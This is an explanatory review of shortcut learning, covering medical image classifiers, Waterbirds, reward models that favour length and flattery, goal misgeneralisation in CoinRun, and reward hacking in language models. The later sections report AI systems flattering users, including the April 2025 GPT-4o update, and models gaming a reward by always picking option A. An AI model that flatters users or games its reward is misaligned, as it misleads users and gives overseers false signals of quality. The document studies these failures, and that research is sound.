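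*Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* reports more encouraging results. It tested five combinations of network design and starting weights. After training on one large collection, the networks lost only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points of AUC on collections from two other institutions. The pneumonia network of 2018 lost 11.6 points in Indiana, but it had learned from two sources with very different disease rates. A network trained on a single source cannot use the hospital as a cue in that way. A small loss is also not evidence against shortcuts such as drains, which would work at the new institutions too.

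Models that learn without labels can also depend on the wrong features outside medicine. Kauffmann and colleagues found that three pretrained networks, when comparing photographs of fish, responded to the people in the pictures and hardly at all to the fish. They also tested a simple factory-inspection program that relied partly on very fine detail in the images. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths such detail away, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4 to 26 percent.

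### Why the background comes first

Researchers often study shortcuts with Waterbirds, a data set that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020. It consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95 percent of waterbirds are on water and 95 percent of landbirds are on land.

A network that uses only the background classifies 95 percent of the training images correctly. When both kinds of bird appear equally often on land and water, its accuracy drops to 50 percent, because it misclassifies every bird that is not on its usual background.

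A network that used the bird's shape could be right about every image, so one might expect training to favour shape in the end. The difficulty is that learning the background first removes most of the error from which the network could learn the shape. To see how much, let *m* be the network's score in favour of the right answer, which is negative if the network favours the wrong one. With the usual loss for a two-way choice, each image pushes on the weights in proportion to its remaining error,

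*e(m) = 1 / (1 + eᵐ)*

where the *e* on the right is the constant 2.718. At the start *m* is zero, so every image has an error of 0.5. Suppose the network now learns a weight *w* for the background, so that *m* is *w* on the 95 percent of images that fit the rule and −*w* on the exceptions. The weight stops growing when the two groups push equally hard in opposite directions:

*0.95 · e(w) = 0.05 · e(−w)*

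This happens when *w* is the natural logarithm of 19, or about 2.9. The error is then 0.05 on each ordinary image and 0.95 on each exception. Shape is right for both groups, so their pushes towards it add up to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, less than a fifth of the 0.5 at the start. Half of this push comes from the few exceptions, which a large network may memorise one by one instead of learning the shape.

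The calculation assumes that the network learns the background first, and the correlation alone does not explain why it should. The push towards the background starts at 0.45, slightly weaker than the push towards shape. But water and land differ in colour and texture over much of the picture, and early layers can detect these differences easily. To recognise a bird's shape, the network has to combine many edges over several layers, and the push towards shape has little effect until it can do this. Researchers call the preference for simple features simplicity bias. They call the later loss of error signal gradient starvation, because the feature learned first deprives the others of the gradient that training uses to adjust weights. Cues compete in a broadly similar way when animals learn.

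LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that training can favor a shortcut in a small network with one layer of units between input and output. Each input is a list of *d* values, each either +1 or −1. The right answer depends on whether the first two values differ (the XOR function). Neither value is informative by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the answer except in a fraction *λ* of the examples.

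In the first phase of training, the shortcut and the XOR feature grow by a similar percentage at each step, but the shortcut has a head start of a factor of about √*d*, which is 100 for an input of 10,000 values. Once the shortcut is large, most examples have little error left, so the XOR feature almost stops growing. The network ends up right on nearly all the examples that fit the shortcut and wrong on nearly all the exceptions. This happens even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

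The proof requires exceptions to become rarer as *d* grows, so it does not cover a fixed rate such as the 5 percent in Waterbirds. For fixed rates, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a simplified version with one unit. Once the shortcut has settled, the core feature grows at the rate

*2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)*

The first factor is the same remaining push as in the bird example. The table applies the formula to a core feature with a starting strength of 0.01. Time is the number of training steps multiplied by the step size.

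| Images that fit the shortcut | Push towards the core feature, compared with the start | Time until the core feature overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 19 percent | 18 |
| 99 percent | 4 percent | 59 |
| 99.9 percent | 0.4 percent | 404 |

In this simplified version, the core feature always outweighs the shortcut eventually, but a developer may stop training long before that. In simulations of the full network with 100 input values, the XOR feature stayed weak when 10 percent of examples were exceptions. With enough exceptions, the network learned XOR late in training but also kept the shortcut in a separate set of units.

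Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the correct label. The networks learned the colour quickly and the digit's shape only later. Adding random noise to the images made them depend more on colour, perhaps because noise hides the outline of a thin digit more than its colour. Using fewer images to calculate each adjustment during training made the networks depend less on colour.

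### How much the network knows about the bird

A network that classifies birds by their backgrounds may still encode their shapes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by retraining only the last layer of a trained network on a small set of images in which the background no longer predicted the type of bird. Accuracy on birds with unusual backgrounds rose sharply. The last layer can only reweight what it receives from the earlier layers, so those layers must already have encoded information about the bird.

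Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) give a less optimistic picture in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They trained pairs of networks in parallel, one on clean images and one on images with a shortcut, while exchanging blocks of layers between them to measure how much each block contributed to the extra errors. They used Waterbirds, photographs of faces, and small pictures with a digit stamped in the corner.

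Both early and later layers contributed to the shortcut, the early ones mostly by encoding the spurious feature and the later ones mostly by losing information about the core feature. Where that information was lost depended largely on how common the shortcut was in the training data and on the method used to adjust the weights.

A hypothetical example shows how the two findings are compatible. Suppose a network trained on clean images misclassifies 10 percent of test images, and one trained with the shortcut misclassifies 30 percent. Retraining the second network's last layer on clean images reduces its error rate to 14 percent. This 16-point improvement comes from information that the network had but did not use. The remaining 4-point gap between the networks is what Tsoy and Konstantinov call core feature forgetting, and no change to the last layer can close it.

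The networks that Kirichenko and colleagues tested on Waterbirds also had the advantage of earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes dozens of kinds of bird. Some of their features useful for recognising birds probably came from ImageNet and survived the later training. A network that starts from random weights and sees hardly any exceptions may have much less to recover, as the XOR result suggests.

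### The dispute over texture and shape

Researchers also disagree about which features ImageNet-trained networks prefer when nobody has planted a shortcut. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 22 percent for a standard network. Training on pictures with randomly replaced textures made the network prefer shape, so its original preference for texture came at least partly from the training data.

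Many researchers took this to mean that image networks, unlike people, recognise surfaces rather than objects. Li and colleagues, for example, say a network might label a hairless cat an elephant because of its skin.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert and colleagues object to tests that force a network to choose between two cues in an artificial picture. They instead suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and measured how much accuracy each network lost. The networks depended mainly on local shape, the small arrangements of edges that make up something like an ear or a wheel. Newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence. Medical networks relied more on colour, and networks for satellite images relied more on texture.

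The two experiments measure different things, so a network could follow texture when texture and shape disagree and still lose more accuracy when local edges are scrambled. The later method probably better shows what networks need for ordinary photographs, while the conflict test is closer to mimicry, where one cue is right and another is wrong. By either measure, the standard network differs from people, who can recognise an object from its overall outline.

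Relying on texture is not always a shortcut, either. Elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant in nearly every photograph a network will be given. It becomes a spurious feature only if the network's task includes pictures that show the skin texture or the animal without the other.

### Remedies and what they require

Average accuracy can be high even when a classifier relies on a shortcut, so researchers usually compare remedies by worst-group accuracy. For Waterbirds, they divide the test images into four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background, and report the lowest group accuracy. A rule that uses only the background has an average accuracy of 95 percent on images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set, but a worst-group accuracy of zero.

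Group DRO, from the work by Sagawa and colleagues that introduced Waterbirds, gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues, 2021) first trains a network briefly and lists the training images that it gets wrong. It then trains a second network with extra weight on those images. Deep Feature Reweighting is the last-layer retraining that Kirichenko and colleagues used. They published approximately these worst-group accuracies for Waterbirds:

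| Method | What developers must know about backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 75 percent |
| Just Train Twice | The background of each image in a separate set, used to choose settings | 87 percent |
| Group DRO | The background of every training image | 91 percent |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | The background of each image in a small set, used for retraining | 93 percent |

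Networks given ordinary training score well above the zero that a rule using only the background would get, so they must already use the bird to some extent. The remedies also lower average accuracy by a few points, because the background helps with typical images.

Each method also depends on an assumption about learning. Just Train Twice works if the first network learns the shortcut before the core feature, because its errors are then mostly images on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof supports this assumption for one simple kind of shortcut. Deep Feature Reweighting works only if the earlier layers have kept enough information about the core feature.

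None of these methods helps much if the training data contain no exceptions and the network has no other source of information about the core feature. This happened with COVID-19 data. If all the positive X-rays come from one source and all the negative ones from another, there are no exceptions to give more weight to, and common remedies fail, according to the Allen School article. DeGrave and colleagues therefore recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative X-rays. The pneumonia study suggests that this would help. When the training set was balanced so that both hospitals had equal disease rates, the network's AUC was nearly the same in Indiana as at the training hospitals.

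Developers can also try to remove a known shortcut from the network itself. Kauffmann and colleagues, for example, deleted the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. Removing information about the source of an image is riskier. The most effective method that Bouaziz and colleagues tried also reduced the model's usefulness the most. One possible reason, given in the 2026 review of foundation models, is that a hospital or scanner can be related to real differences in how severe or visible a disease is. Editing images, as in *RoentMod*, keeps this information but requires a tool that can change one feature without disturbing the others.

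These remedies are easiest to apply once someone has identified the shortcut, which can be difficult even within one hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in more than 6,000 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41 percent) than in the emergency department (33 percent). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

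## Reward models that favour long answers

When developers train a chatbot, a network called the reward model scores the answers that a language model writes, and the developers train the language model to get high scores. If the reward model overvalues length, the answers become longer, so its errors affect the answers it has to score next. In the pneumonia study, by contrast, the hospitals did not change their X-rays in response to the networks that read them.

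### From comparisons to scores

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers. For many requests, no program can check whether an answer is good, so the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on people's judgements.

People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, learns to predict their choices. A separate language model then writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the original model helps keep the text sensible.

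The usual formula for the pairwise choice dates from 1952. If answer A has the score *R*(A) and answer B has the score *R*(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

*P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))*

Suppose A scores 0.25 and B scores −0.45. Then *e* to the power 0.25 is 1.28, *e* to the power −0.45 is 0.64, and the probability that the person chooses A is 1.28/1.92, or about 67 percent. If the person chose A, the error is 0.33, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the person chose B, the error is 0.67, and training adjusts the scores in the opposite direction by about twice as much.

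### What length contributed in 2023

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers. They used language models with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, and three sets of comparisons between answers. In WebGPT, people judged answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical forum. In RLCD, a language model wrote the better and worse answers under different instructions.

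The team grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the scores before and after training within each group. If training improved something other than length, scores should rise within the groups. The last two columns of the table show how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's, according to a panel of simulated AI judges.

| Comparisons | Average length in the data | Model's answers before and after training | Reward gain not due to length | Wins with the reward model | Wins with length as the only reward |
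|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 169 tokens | 100 to 230 | 2 percent | 58 percent | 56 percent |
| Stack | 236 tokens | 203 to 257 | 53 percent | 58 percent | 59 percent |
| RLCD | 45 tokens | 59 to 94 | 27 percent | 63 percent | 64 percent |

For the last column, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a target length and less to shorter or longer ones. The formula did about as well as the reward model.

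The AI judges may themselves favour longer answers, but that does not fully explain the result. The longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model won only 48 percent of the time, even though these answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for answers from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged padding and led to more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, answers from length-only training won less often in all three tasks.

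The data only mildly favoured longer answers. The longer answer won 56 percent of the comparisons in WebGPT, 60 percent in Stack and 63 percent in RLCD. Yet the WebGPT reward model's scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward models were most confident about pairs in which the longer answer had won, and their most confident errors were mostly on pairs in which the shorter one had won. Length was probably an easy feature to learn that removed much of the error early in training, like the backgrounds in the bird photographs.

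Balancing the data, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, had mixed results. On Stack, the resulting answers were 148 tokens long and beat those from ordinary training 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length, but the reward model then predicted people's choices little better than chance. On RLCD, most of the correlation remained.

A longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs, so length is sometimes a legitimate feature. It is spurious when the reward model scores an answer higher than its content justifies because the answer is long.

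### Reward models compared with people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time, either length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, so that its effect could be separated from the rest of the answer. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases on average, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and vagueness. The added features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive one with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

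Lists were the least serious problem because the reward models and people both strongly favoured them. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but the two made different choices on about 41 percent of pairs. Similar overall rates can therefore hide many disagreements over which answer is better.

The team then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had one of these features added. Average disagreement fell to 32.5 percent. It fell most for vagueness (23 percentage points) and jargon (17 points), but only 3 points for length. Disagreement about flattery and lists rose by 4 to 5 points, because the extra training made the reward models penalize these features more than people did.

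Overcorrection also appears in newer reward models whose developers tried to remove the preference for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a correct answer stretched to almost three times the length. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer ones, including the leader of a standard ranking at the time, picked it less often when it was long. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer also lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent.

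Fein and colleagues corrected the length bias without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal values for long correct answers and for short ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. Before the model scored each answer, they subtracted the part of its internal values that lay along that direction. In the older model, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate benchmark. Average accuracy on that benchmark across the five models fell by less than one point.

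Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, collected cases in which people preferred an answer despite its length and formatting. Five reward models agreed with people in only 33 percent of these cases, and in 51 percent after a correction to the final layer for several features at once. The test contains only exceptions to the shortcut, so these figures are comparable to worst-group accuracy for the bird classifiers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers finer details of format, such as paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks.

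Liu and colleagues also trained language models with the original and corrected versions of one of the reward models. One language model's answers grew from 274 words to 331 with the original version but only to 285 with the corrected one, and an AI judge rated the shorter answers slightly better. All of these tests used openly available reward models, so the figures may not apply to large companies' private ones.

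### Why flattery is harder to remove

Fein and colleagues tested for flattery by taking questions that a reward model could already answer correctly, adding a wrong answer suggested by the user, and measuring how often the model then favoured it. The rate ranged from 24 to 63 percent. Subtracting a direction for agreement did not solve the problem, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. One reward model agreed with correct suggestions 99.6 percent of the time and with wrong ones 58 percent. When users are usually right, agreement with them is useful evidence that an answer is correct, so it is hard to remove without losing information.

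The bias can also come from people. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still reward flattery if they preferred flattering answers. In the jargon and vagueness results, by contrast, the reward models favoured those features much more than people did.

OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025 with GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said the changes had weakened its main reward signal (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

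### Training that seeks out the error

A fixed classifier fails when its data change for an outside reason, such as a move to a different hospital. During RLHF, the reward model's own scores change the language model's answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason not to treat RLHF as ordinary training on labelled examples. In Singhal's WebGPT experiment, the language model's answers were shorter than the comparison-data average at the start and 36 percent longer than that average at the end. The cuckoo chick's rapid begging similarly exaggerates a cue to which the receiver already responds.

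Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived how much a trait changes under ideal training with a fixed reward model. Let *g* be 1 if an answer flatters the user and 0 if it does not, let *r* be its score, and let *β* be the strength of the training. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight *w*, equal to *e* to the power *βr*, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The change in the share of flattering answers is then

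*new share − old share = Cov(g, w) / mean(w)*

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if flattering answers tend to have larger weights. The covariance and the mean are both taken over the answers that the language model gave before training.

Suppose 20 percent of answers flatter the user and score one point more than the others. With *β* = 1, training multiplies their weight relative to the others by 2.72, which raises their share to 40 percent. Their share rises to 65 percent with *β* = 2 and to 83 percent with *β* = 3. If flattering answers scored one point less than the others, training with *β* = 1 would reduce their share to 8 percent.

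In evolutionary biology, the Price equation describes the effect of selection on a trait in the same form, with the number of offspring in place of *w*. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies it to both learning algorithms and natural selection. RLHF also resembles selection in that the training program needs only a score for each answer the language model produces. By contrast, the calculation that made model birds look larger required information about how the network would respond to a change in each pixel.

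Shapira and colleagues tested reward models on questions in which the user expressed a false belief. For 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected the error. The team then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased flattery on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the rest.

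An error in the reward model matters only if it varies with something training can change. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same amount to every score, which is harmless because the ranking stays the same. With harmful errors, stronger training often improves answers at first and then makes them worse, even as their scores keep rising. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how researchers demonstrate this by using a large reward model in place of people. They train a smaller reward model on the large one's choices, optimise a language model against the smaller one, and check the answers with the large one.

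### When a correction moves the problem

Correcting for one cue can lead a language model to exaggerate another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with an added penalty for length. As they increased the penalty, average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty caused neither change. A likely reason is that a length penalty discourages the language model from expressing doubt, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

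Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers may not show whether the correction removed the bias, moved it to another feature or went too far and made answers worse. Lamparth and colleagues proved this with four cases that have the same reward model and the same correction, and differ only in the language model that training starts from. The test gives identical results for all four, even if it includes the true quality of every answer.

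They recommend optimising a language model against the corrected reward model and then measuring the quality, length, confidence and flattery of its answers. They reviewed 30 published studies of corrections, and none reported enough to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved to another feature. The main comparison in Liu and colleagues' later study covers quality, wordiness and flattery in the trained models' answers, but not confidence. Even the full check could miss a bias that had moved to a feature nobody measures.

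### Where the likeness to mimicry stops

A cuckoo whose egg looks more like the host's leaves more descendants at the host's expense. A language model does not reproduce by getting a high score from a reward model, and the same developers usually control both models and want both to work. The reward model's environment is therefore not hostile in Sterelny's sense, although optimisation can produce misleading answers much as selection produces misleading eggs.

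Hosts evolve better defences over generations, whereas developers can retrain the reward model whenever they choose, using new judgements of the language model's latest answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that the harm from optimising too far tended to shrink over repeated rounds of retraining. However, the language model often failed to recover from early damage with some ways of starting each round. Developers can also withdraw a model, as OpenAI began to do with the GPT-4o update three days after releasing it.

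Retraining on new judgements does not help if they have the same bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery will be stronger when users rate the answers to their own questions, since a user with a false belief may prefer to see it confirmed. Using an AI judge does not necessarily solve this. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model chose between answers under written principles that discourage flattery, but the reward model fitted to its choices still rewarded flattery. That reward model had a separate, visible weight for flattery, so the researchers could change it to a penalty. A larger penalty substantially reduced how much the trained model's ratings of the same content depended on whether the user liked it.

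## The game-playing agent that ignored the coin

Training can go wrong even when every reward is correct. In the best-known case, a program learned to play a video game in which it earned reward only by collecting a coin. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to where the coin used to be. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) presented this as the first demonstration of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the experiment to explain the term.

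### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment and sometimes receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, takes in what the agent observes and gives each possible action a probability. In the method used here, a second output, the critic, estimates the reward still to come. Training makes the actions the agent took more likely in similar situations if it then receives more reward than the critic estimated, such as 10 when the estimate was 6, and less likely if it receives less.

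Cobbe and colleagues introduced the game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents play levels they have never seen. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and must get past pits, saws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level. A program generates the levels, so new ones are always available.

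Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

### What happened when the coin moved

In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

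The agent often collected the coin anyway, because the coin was in its way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels in which the coin had been moved. The agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of them, compared with 55.5 percent for a program that chose at random between three ways of moving right. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

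Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made a cleaner comparison by also testing agents with the coin invisible. They used a different training algorithm and averaged ten training runs. The agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. In the original experiment, the agents missed the coin slightly less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so it may have influenced them slightly.

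### Robust skill and robust choice of goal

The obstacles differed from level to level, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves and had to learn a general skill. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward in every training level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. More levels of the same kind would have improved the agent's skill without removing the ambiguity.

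The agent therefore handled obstacles robustly, but what it pursued depended on a single feature that had always accompanied the coin. Similarly, the reed warbler judges eggs by several cues but does not judge whether a chick is its own.

Skill can make a wrong goal more harmful. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert program around a simulated world. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill. When they replaced the expert with a program that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it efficiently and kept losing points, even though it could observe the penalties. It did worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

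Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in mazes. They trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. In a second version, they trained the agent to reach a yellow line whose position varied, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. This second result is not clearly an error, because nothing in training determined whether colour or shape mattered.

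### How much variation prevents the failure

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure. In a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), Adam Shimi read the graph as showing a threefold reduction, and noticed that agents trained with more randomly placed coins died or got stuck more often.

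Moving the coin in 2 percent of levels has a surprisingly large effect for such a small change in the rewards. If an agent that heads for the end still gets 59 percent of moved coins, it misses the other 41 percent, which is only 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8 percent, of all the coins it could collect. Shah and colleagues got a similar benefit by spreading coins over only the last fifth of the level during training. Their agents could then find coins anywhere.

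The 2 percent figure is not a general rule. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three simple maze tasks and varied the share of training levels in which the intended and unintended goals required different behaviour. Ordinary training produced the intended goal once these levels made up about 1 percent of the total in one task and about 10 percent in the other two.

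They also proved that rare exceptions may not be enough to teach the agent the right goal. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share *α* of the levels separates the two goals. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most *α* on average. If training stops once the agent is within *ε* of the best possible average, and *α* is no larger than *ε*, the agent can finish training with the wrong goal.

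They propose choosing training levels by regret, which is the best reward possible in a level minus the reward the agent gets. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. A second program looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more practice on them, so the rare exceptions become common in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent within *ε* of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within *ε* of the best average reward on any mixture of the available levels.

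The practical methods did not achieve this guarantee, but they usually did better than ordinary training. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1 percent of levels, all of them trained agents to go for the cheese, while ordinary training did not. In a harder task with keys and chests, one method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret poorly. The approach also needs levels that separate the two goals, which must either exist already or be ones the second program can create, and the reward in those levels must be correct.

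Armstrong and colleagues instead let a trained agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward. Their proprietary algorithm then produced two candidate goals that both fitted the original training, and a person chose between them by looking at one picture for each. After 100,000 more steps of training towards the chosen goal, compared with 200 million steps originally, the agent got the coin in 71.7 percent of levels. Since the extra training was so short, the agent probably kept most of its skill and had to learn only what to use it for.

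### A goal or a habit?

One could describe the CoinRun agent as wanting to reach the end of the level, or merely as having a habit of moving right. The term goal misgeneralisation covers both cases, because Shah and colleagues apply it whenever a system's behaviour fits an unintended goal, whether or not the system represents that goal internally. Whether the agent had a goal in a stronger sense depends partly on which account of agency one accepts (discussed in a later section), but some experiments narrow the possibilities.

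Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's value estimate was highest just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the agent had been trying to reach the place with the highest estimate, it should have stopped there. Instead, it went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The policy and the critic had learned different things from the same rewards, and neither had learned to value the coin.

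This rules out the wall as the agent's target, but its goal could still have been to get as far right as possible. A better test would be a level where the agent must first go a long way left to reach the end. An agent with a habit of moving right would get stuck, while one with the goal of reaching the end might find the way round. The maze agent already faced a similar test, because the path to the upper right corner of a maze often leads away from that corner, so its behaviour is harder to explain as a habit of moving in one direction.

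Langosco and colleagues also tried a statistical test for paths through a grid. It compares an agent heading for some square with a "device", a simple rule that chooses each step from what is directly ahead. Let *A* be the average probability of the path over all possible target squares, and *D* its average probability over all such rules. If the two explanations are equally likely to begin with, the probability that an agent produced the path is

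*A / (A + D)*

Paths that led efficiently to a goal's old position scored above 99.9 percent, while those that wandered at random until they met a memorised route scored 7 percent. But the researchers had written a program to produce these paths, and the calculation is impractical for a game as complex as CoinRun. The test might also attribute a straight walk to the right to a device, because a quarter of the simple rules respond to an empty square with a step to the right, while only a small share of the possible targets would lead to exactly that walk.

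jbkjr and Langosco looked inside the network for information about the coin, using tools that show which parts of the picture raise the critic's estimate. The coin seemed to raise the estimate in ordinary levels but generally not when the coin was somewhere else. Several groups of units responded to pictures with coins, though only in combination with other things, such as saws. Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment that the test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so moving the coin was not the only change.

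Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found stronger evidence that the policy was not using information about the coin. They let the agent hand control to an expert whenever its action probabilities indicated uncertainty. It seldom handed over control when it met a coin in the middle of a level, and did so most often at the right-hand wall. One possible explanation, which they mention, is that the agent detected that there was no coin. A simpler one is that levels had always ended at the wall in training, so the policy had never learned what to do next.

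They then trained two other networks to decide when the expert should take over. One took the picture as input and handed control to the expert 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was visible and never when it was not. The other took the output of the agent's second-to-last layer and handed over control less often with a coin in view (6.1 percent) than without (13.4 percent), seeming to respond to ledges instead. Earlier layers may still have encoded the coin, but if the layer that feeds the policy's final choice does not, the agent cannot have compared the coin with the end of the level and preferred the end.

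### Consistent preferences for new objects

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes 108 agents trained to reach objects of a certain colour and shape in mazes, most of them on one object and then another. Brown and Young then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. They gave every object a score and predicted the choices from the difference in scores, as reward models do with pairs of answers. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing. If the agents had only narrow habits, one might expect their choices between objects they had never seen together to be erratic.

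Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, whereas the agent in the earlier maze experiment had followed colour. The objects or the networks may explain the difference. The agents also kept some of their tendency to go to the first object after training on the second.

Brown and Young explain this with a model inspired by theories of animal conditioning, in which training raises the values of an object's features until they add up to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 10 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 5 each. If the next target is a red diamond, red already supplies 5, so training adds 2.5 to each feature, bringing red to 7.5 and diamond to 2.5. The agent would then value a red cross at 12.5 and prefer it to the red diamond it has just learned to reach. Learned attraction to features could therefore be enough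 to produce a consistent ranking of new objects.

### The same failure in language models

Shah and colleagues found a case that involved no reinforcement learning. They showed the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before it could evaluate an expression. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it still asked "What's 6?" first.

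*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a closer counterpart to CoinRun. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train ten language models on four-option school mathematics questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, but the reward depended only on the chosen option and the format. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with the options shuffled.

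After training on questions whose answer was always at A, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94 percent of the time on new questions with shuffled options. Its accuracy was 31 percent, compared with 82 percent after ordinary training. The larger Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, mostly kept answering correctly. The shortcut may have increased their reward less, because a model that already solves the questions gets nearly the full reward without it.

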